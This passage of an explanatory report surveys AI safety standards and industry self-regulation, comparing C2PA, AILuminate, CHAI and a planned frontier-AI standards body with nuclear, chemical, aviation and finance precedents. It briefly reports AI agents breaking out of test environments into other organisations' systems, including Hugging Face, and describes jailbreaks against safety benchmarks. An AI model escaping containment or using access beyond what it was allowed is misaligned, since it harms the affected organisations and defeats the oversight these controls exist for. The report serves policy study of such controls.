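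In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. This is worrying even if nobody stalled on purpose, because delaying a law until its standards are ready gives every company that wants the law later a reason to be slow in committee.

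This work doesn't cover the most capable general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for them and pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give developers the same legal presumption as following a standard.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has had an easier task because its members disagree less about the goal. They all want a reliable way to show where an image came from, and developing a shared format for this is pre-competitive work. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and camera makers such as Leica, Nikon and Sony have built its standard into some of their products.

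The standard describes a signed record, which the coalition calls a content credential. A press photograph might get one as follows:

1. The camera notes the time, the device and the fact that it took the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, which would be different if even one pixel changed.
3. It signs the notes and the hash with a secret key. A certificate shows that the key belongs to a camera from that manufacturer.
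4. It stores the signed record inside the image file.
5. When an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, the editing software adds a second signed record that describes the crop and refers to the first.
6. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificates in a list of trusted issuers.

An AI image generator does the same, but its record names an AI model as the source. If someone changes the picture without adding a record, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

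But the record is easy to remove altogether. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many social media platforms delete it when they compress an upload. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing one proves nothing. The coalition's partial remedy is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image, which software can use to find the lost record in a database. This works only if somebody maintains the database and the platform checks it.

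A valid record can also mislead, because it shows who signed a file but not whether the scene was real. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer used the Z6III's multiple-exposure feature to make the camera sign an image it hadn't properly captured.

Measurements from 2025 suggest that many image generators didn't mark their output adequately and that platforms often failed to label AI content. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight platforms,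 only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. Some of these platforms belong to members of the coalition, but joining commits a company to little. A platform that labels AI content also pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to publishers and the public.

### AILuminate

Unlike C2PA's members, who had to agree on a file format, competitors creating a safety benchmark have to agree on what counts as a bad answer and then accept a public grade. MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI chips, published the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia worked on it with academics and civil society groups.

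They agreed on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. MLCommons sends a model 12,000 prompts, and a group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. The grade depends on how the model compares with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from openly available models:

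| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times its share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, or 240 out of 12,000. A model with 100 bad answers would get "very good", and one with 400 would get "fair". A model must give fewer than 12 bad answers to get "excellent", and none did in the first results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "very good" and GPT-4o got "good".

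A model can get a good overall grade despite a serious weakness in one category. If there were 1,000 prompts in each category and all 100 bad answers were about suicide, the model would fail on 10% of those prompts, five times the reference system's share. It would be graded "poor" on suicide but still "very good" overall. For this reason, MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category.

The top grade also requires very accurate judges. If they wrongly flagged one good answer in 200, even a perfect model would receive 60 failures and miss the grade.

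The main protection against cheating is that MLCommons keeps the 12,000 test prompts secret. Developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. If a developer trained its model to pass the practice prompts specifically, the model would score worse on the official test, and a large gap between the two scores would expose this. The secret prompts will gradually leak as more models take the test, because companies can record the prompts sent to their models, so MLCommons has to keep replacing them.

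Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. A model that refused every request would get an excellent grade, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness. The benchmark also uses straightforward requests, whereas criminals try to get around safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons released an early version of a second benchmark that adds jailbreaks, which lowered the safety scores of 39 models by about 20 percentage points on average.

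### The Coalition for Health AI

A hospital can't learn from a general benchmark whether a diagnostic tool will work on its own patients. Suppose a tool finds 90% of tumours at the hospital that supplied its training data but only 75% at another, which has older scanners. Among 200 patients with tumours at each hospital, it would miss 20 at the first and 50 at the second. The developer may not know about this difference, because it has no access to the second hospital's records.

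The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of laboratories to test health AI tools. Universities and hospital groups, including Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, started the coalition in 2021, and Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms have taken part. A developer would submit its tool to a laboratory, which would test it on patient records from outside the developer's data. The results would go into a short standard summary, like a nutrition label, so that hospitals could compare products. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories, and its 2024 draft rules would have required them to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

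Large hospital groups were the obvious candidates to run the laboratories because they have the records. But some also develop or sell AI tools, so a start-up might have to pay a competitor to test its product and show that competitor how the product works. Republican members of Congress raised this conflict of interest in 2024. In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told Politico that the coalition didn't speak for the government and compared it to a cartel. Start-ups and their investors had similar complaints, and feared that expensive tests would benefit companies that could easily pay for them.

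CHAI replied that its standards are voluntary, that it doesn't regulate anyone, and that its members include many start-ups as well as hospitals that serve poorer patients. This answers only part of the criticism, because a start-up can be a member without having much say over the rules, and a voluntary test isn't really optional if large hospitals won't buy a product without it. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. It would help more to bar a laboratory from testing any product that competes with its owner's, and to charge small developers less.

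CHAI has since put less emphasis on the laboratories. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US health care organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI and planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. Under this plan, the hospital has to show that it chooses and monitors its tools carefully. This threatens start-ups less, though a small hospital may find it hard to do.

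### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A hospital can ignore CHAI's guidance today, but it would find it hard to do so if the Joint Commission required compliance for accreditation. Most voluntary standards become compulsory in a similar way, when someone with power over a company insists on them.

The requirement to meet a standard often comes from a customer. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of AI systems for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A large buyer can impose a standard this way within a year or two, without waiting for a law. The cost is hardest on small suppliers, since an audit costs a firm with ten employees nearly as much as a firm with a hundred.

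Insurers can do the same by charging less for certified products or refusing to cover uncertified ones. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI harms from general business policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, offers a way to get cover. It wrote a standard called AIUC-1 for areas such as security, data protection and reliability. Outside auditors check a company's agents against the standard, with technical tests at least every three months, and the results help set the terms of insurance.

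If an uncertified agent had a 4% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim and a certified one had a 1% chance, the insurer's expected annual cost would be $200,000 for the uncertified agent and $50,000 for the certified one. Certification could then lower premiums by up to $150,000 a year. An insurer that loses money on bad agents has a strong reason to keep its standard strict, but it also wants customers, which gives it a reason to loosen it. There have been so few claims that nobody yet knows whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

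Governments can also write a standard into law, as the EU does through harmonised standards. California's approach may matter more for content credentials. A state law passed in 2025 requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance records that follow a widely adopted standard and tell users about them. It also bars platforms from knowingly stripping those records where keeping them is technically feasible. This addresses the weakest point in C2PA's system, which the coalition couldn't fix by asking its own members. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. That duty has applied to certain older systems since 2 December 2026.

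Courts may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if no law mentions it. But following common practice isn't always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugboat companies supplied them. By the same reasoning, AI developers couldn't protect themselves simply by agreeing on a weak standard. Under competition law, courts also limit how far companies may use a standard to shut out rivals.

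In the EU, the courts have gone further and treat harmonised standards as part of the law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, although private bodies hold the copyright (Euronews, 2024). The European Commission argues that this doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants, which have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court hadn't decided that question. Her office's inquiry led to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), which it published on 27 November.

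## What safety cooperation achieved in older industries

A standard protects people only if someone checks that companies follow it and can act against those that don't. AI companies have had a few years to try this, while nuclear operators, chemical makers, airlines and stockbrokers have had decades, and their results differ widely.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Airlines | Stockbroking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
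| US body or program | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Responsible Care, 1989 | Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 1997 | FINRA, 2007 (predecessor 1939) |
| Trigger | Three Mile Island accident | Bhopal disaster and loss of public trust | Forecasts of more crashes as traffic grew | The 1929 crash and the laws that followed |
| Who inspects | The institute's staff and engineers from other utilities | At first nobody, later outside auditors | The government, helped by data that airlines share | FINRA's own examiners |
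| Sanction | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which nobody used in the first decade | Government penalties for reckless conduct | Fines, suspensions and bans |
| Main measure | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses | Toxic emissions | Risk of death per flight | Complaints and disciplinary cases |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that title, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. In the two-firm example, this means that L, the loss a firm suffers when either firm has an accident,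 is very large.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. An inspection went as follows:

1. Every two years, a team of about 20 visited each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only.
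2. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more reviewing its findings. It looked at maintenance and training, and watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator.
3. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year, INPO's president read out every grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

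Executives thought this pressure worked better than penalties or public embarrassment, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but was less sure about some of its coal plants.

The utilities' jointly owned insurer, which covers damage to their plants, also charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried.

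INPO can't close a plant, but it can report serious problems to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The commission ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

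The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and reported that the average number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. Workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, made a more careful comparison of 47 plants that were running before the accident. They estimated the risk of an unplanned outage, which usually begins with an emergency shutdown that strains the equipment. They adjusted for factors that affect this risk, such as the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991. At Peach Bottom's two reactors, the risk in 1986–1991 was still about 95% of the pre-accident average for all plants, which is some evidence that INPO was right to target Peach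 Bottom.

It is much harder to show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The regulator began its own program in 1980, with more inspections, better control rooms and more training, and David and colleagues describe the regulator as leading the reforms. Every US nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare with members. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

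Changes in ownership may explain some of the later gains. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after price-regulated utilities sold reactors to independent power companies. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect. The evidence fits the view that INPO and a strong regulator worked well together, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from INPO.

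The two together still missed a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. The regulator published a rating that placed the plant among the country's best on the same day it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins (Lochbaum, 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*). A task force concluded that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). In a confidential report, INPO blamed the owner for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might be wider. The public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to The New York Times (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*).

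### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with a program called Responsible Care, and the main US trade association adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The association required its members to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste, for example, but let each choose how much. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and the association didn't require outside checks. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program but hadn't expelled any by the end of the 1990s.

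*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough, using the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

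Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity. They divided the amount of each of 246 chemicals by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emitted 10 pounds of one of the most toxic chemicals would score 10, while one that emitted 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 2. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total score with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

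Members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

King and Lenox blame opportunism. A company with a poor record could join to look respectable and then make little effort, because nobody checked. Membership also made companies look alike, so outsiders found it harder to identify the worst ones. Since the program began as a response to distrust, the association could help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution.

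The evidence that the program did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, members still improved more slowly at the company level, but the result was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

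The industry later tightened the program. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and required outside verification of security measures, as its representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King's research had a direct role in the program's improvement, according to a federal report that he cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

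Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results in two 2013 studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% in 1988–2001, before the program required certification by outside auditors. They also estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69% in 1996–2010. That period includes years before and after certification began, so the figure doesn't show how much the auditors contributed. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions because accidents injure their own workers and make the news.

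### Aviation

In 1997, two US commissions recommended cutting the aviation accident rate by 80% within ten years. Without a cut, growing traffic could have raised fatal commercial accidents to nine a year by 2007, according to the congressional auditor GAO. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with the industry in 1997. CAST adopted the 80% target, applying it to the risk of death on US commercial flights.

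The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk by the share of people on board who die. A crash that kills all ten people on a small plane counts as one full planeload, while one that kills 30 of 300 counts as a tenth. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that killed people or destroyed the aircraft, with a combined total of 13.9 full planeloads.

*Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and that CAST then aimed to cut it by a further 50% between 2010 and 2025. The FAA gives some of the credit for the 83% fall to new aircraft and regulations. Flying was also already getting safer. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has halved about every ten years for five decades. On that trend, half the 1998 risk would have remained in 2008,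 but only 17% did. Even if CAST deserved all the credit for the difference, it would have removed about two-thirds of the risk that the trend left. The 83% figure also depends on the choice of years, since it leaves out a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people in February 2009.

The evidence for data sharing is more convincing in individual cases. Planes carry an alarm that sounds when they fly too close to the ground. Pooled reports showed that it often went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore it. A single airline, seeing only a few false alarms, might have dismissed them as bad luck. CAST worked out two changes that reduced the false alarms. By 2018, the database of pooled reports covered airlines with 99% of US commercial operations.

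Airlines and their staff shared this information because the FAA had made it fairly safe to do so:

- Pilots, mechanics and others can report their own honest mistakes without punishment.
- The FAA can keep voluntary reports from the public.
- A non-profit research organisation, MITRE, holds the pooled data and removes airlines' names before others see the results.
- None of this protects reckless or deliberate violations, for which the FAA can take away an airline's right to fly.

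The FAA would rather hear about a mistake than have an operator hide it for fear of punishment (FAA, 2016). In 2017, for example, a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway by mistake. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so they had seen only the taxiway's. Their report allowed the airport to fix a fault that could have misled other crews.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

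### Finance

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would imitate the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit with much stronger legal powers than INPO. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and in 1938 it passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their members. FINRA succeeded an association that registered in 1939. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

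The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This supervision also makes FINRA's powers lawful. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not wield that much government power alone.

Member firms fund FINRA through fees, and FINRA keeps the fines it collects. Its examiners can demand documents and testimony, and it can fine, suspend or ban firms and individual brokers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record for FINRA, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. The fine was about 3% of the company's revenue that year.

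Critics call FINRA too lenient, and its own public records partly support them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

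FINRA also failed to stop two of the largest frauds in US history. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before the scheme collapsed. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud was even larger, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite its government powers.

It is hard to tell how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because they all have to join. A voluntary SEC program offers a rough comparison. From 2004, it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. According to the oil spill commission, the SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices.

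### What the successes had in common

Nuclear operators and chemical companies both worried about a shared reputation, but the nuclear program had regular inspections and a regulator that could act on the findings. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Concern about a shared reputation seems to motivate companies to join a program but does little to ensure that they make an effort once they have joined.

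Four industries are too few to prove this. King and Lenox note that nuclear power also had fewer companies and that price regulation reduced competition between them. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also credits a strong industry leader and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably and cited research that found peer pressure more important than formal sanctions. But King and Lenox looked for an effect of such pressure on emissions and found none.

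The case for having a regulator ready to step in is stronger, because self-regulation has failed badly without one. Besides the investment banks, the commission cites US power companies, which opposed rules for toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. The government left the matter to the companies, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

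Sanctions need to fit the conduct. Leniency works for pilots' honest mistakes because pilots don't want to crash, but it works much less well for brokers who profit by cheating customers. An AI company will probably need both protection for engineers who report flaws and penalties for managers who skip a test to release a model sooner.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but no AI accident has yet threatened the whole industry the way Three Mile Island threatened nuclear power. Customers can also tell one chatbot from another, so a careful developer might gain from a rival's accident.

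AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition of inspection. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't send inspectors into its members' offices, and it has published no penalties for members that neglect safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have published only one round of tests on each other's models. Insurers have too few AI claims to price risk as the nuclear insurer does.

The US government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could take Anthropic's models offline, so the threat of a shutdown does exist. But every nuclear plant needed a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own inspectors and could judge whether INPO's complaints were justified.

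AI also differs from the older industries in ways that better rules can't easily change:

- **Few firms.** The Forum has six members, which makes it easier for each to watch the others. But an AI developer's inspectors would come from its closest competitors, whereas most nuclear utilities sold power in separate areas and lost little by teaching one another. A small group can also cooperate against the public, as German carmakers did when they agreed to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases.
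- **Fast-changing technology.** A nuclear plant changes little between inspections two years apart. In that time, an AI developer may release several generations of models.
- **Foreign rivals.** An American utility couldn't lose its customers to a reactor in China, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Strict rules for American developers might therefore push some users towards models that the rules don't cover.
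- **No agreed measure of safety.** An emergency shutdown means much the same at every reactor, and a death means the same on every airline. AI developers have no comparable count.

Without a measure of its effects, cooperation on AI safety would be hard to evaluate. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There would still be a 55% chance of ten years without one. If cooperation halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 74%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that cooperation had helped. Nuclear researchers could learn more because they studied emergency shutdowns, which were common enough to count. AI developers could count how often their models work around a restriction in ordinary use, but they would first have to agree on what qualifies and let someone else check the figures.

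## A standards body founded by AI companies, and the White House commitments

In 2026 the leading US AI developers took steps towards the kind of common rules and outside inspectors that nuclear operators had. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Separately, six companies promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls. So far neither arrangement includes a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

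### How the plan arose

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers, rather than proposing a new federal agency. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the organisation would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract technical talent and pay for the computing that large tests require.

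The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the idea privately before 12 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks had been going on for several weeks and that the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver.

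The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Pressure to act had grown since a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and code, during a security test.

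On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December it doesn't appear to have launched, and the companies haven't announced a final name or any members besides the three founders.

The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming SAFA's chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but each has a conflict of interest because METR might need SAFA's accreditation and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which SAFA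 would oversee.

### What it would do

SAFA would support outside tests of new models before their release. A common rule could guarantee evaluators, say, four weeks with the finished model and enough computing power to test it thoroughly. Their access would then no longer depend on each developer's goodwill. Nobody has reported that SAFA could block a release if the tests went badly.

It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. But as long as each company uses its own definition of an incident, outsiders can't compare the totals.

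They also need to know how much each company's models were used. If one developer reports 12 incidents in 4 million agent tasks and another reports 3 in 500,000, the second has the higher rate, with 6 incidents per million tasks compared with 3 for the first. Shared rules for defining incidents and counting tasks would give the industry something like the nuclear operators' count of emergency shutdowns.

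SAFA is also meant to turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific requirements. A promise to test a model thoroughly, for example, could become a minimum number of weeks and a list of tests. How strict the requirements are would depend on how SAFA makes decisions. Suppose one of the three founders is willing to test for up to two weeks, another for up to four and the third for up to eight. If all of them must agree, the minimum will be two weeks. A majority could set it at four, but the company with the two-week limit might then leave.

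Finally, SAFA would set the qualifications for people who audit models and laboratories. This function probably has the most obvious conflict of interest, because the founders would influence who may inspect them. American accounting had a similar problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that put a separate board, supervised by the SEC, in charge of inspecting the auditors of listed companies. SAFA could at least leave accreditation to people who don't work for its members.

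### What the founders haven't settled

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies haven't set out how SAFA would enforce its rules. A developer that left SAFA or was expelled could stay in business, unlike a broker expelled by FINRA. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if large customers, insurers or the government required membership.

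They also have to decide which models count as "frontier" models. One option is to set a threshold for the computing used in training, as California's frontier AI law does at 10²⁶ operations. This is easy to apply, but a model distilled from a stronger one might fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. SAFA could instead use a model's measured abilities, which are closer to what matters, but then somebody has to test a model before knowing whether it counts as frontier.

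李 reports that the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. An exemption would save these developers money, but if they also have no say in the rules, they may later have to meet requirements their competitors wrote. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

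It is also unclear whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, already does some of this work. Some members of the SAFA working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests. Extra tests could find more faults, but two testers could also repeat each other's work or reach different conclusions about the same model. Government testers have an advantage with nuclear and some biological risks, because a private body may not have access to the classified information that the tests require.

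According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that a new body might not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public worries about risk. All three of SAFA's founders already belong to the Forum. SAFA would add something new if it could inspect companies or hold them to a standard, but its founders have not yet defined those powers.

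### The White House accord

Five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page document at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

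The companies agreed to four layers of control. An agent that breaks out of a test environment shows what each is for:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should detect the agent's escape, or preferably prevent it.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. It should find out why the agent could get out.
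3. **An external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working, without relying on the company's word for it.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and banks use a similar one. But a board committee is only as independent as the board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who insist on delaying a model.

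The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This work overlaps with SAFA's plans and brings in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal body. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

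The original document had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
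| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last of these is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

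The order of the dates is odd too. The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check companies against, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. SAFA probably won't exist by the end of December, so the companies will also choose their auditors before anyone has accredited them. Still, the deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has acted. If one of the six has no auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a public deadline.

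### One audit and the choices still open

A developer could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December to check the controls that should keep its agents out of other people's computer systems. But the accord leaves open decisions that determine whether the audit would protect anyone.

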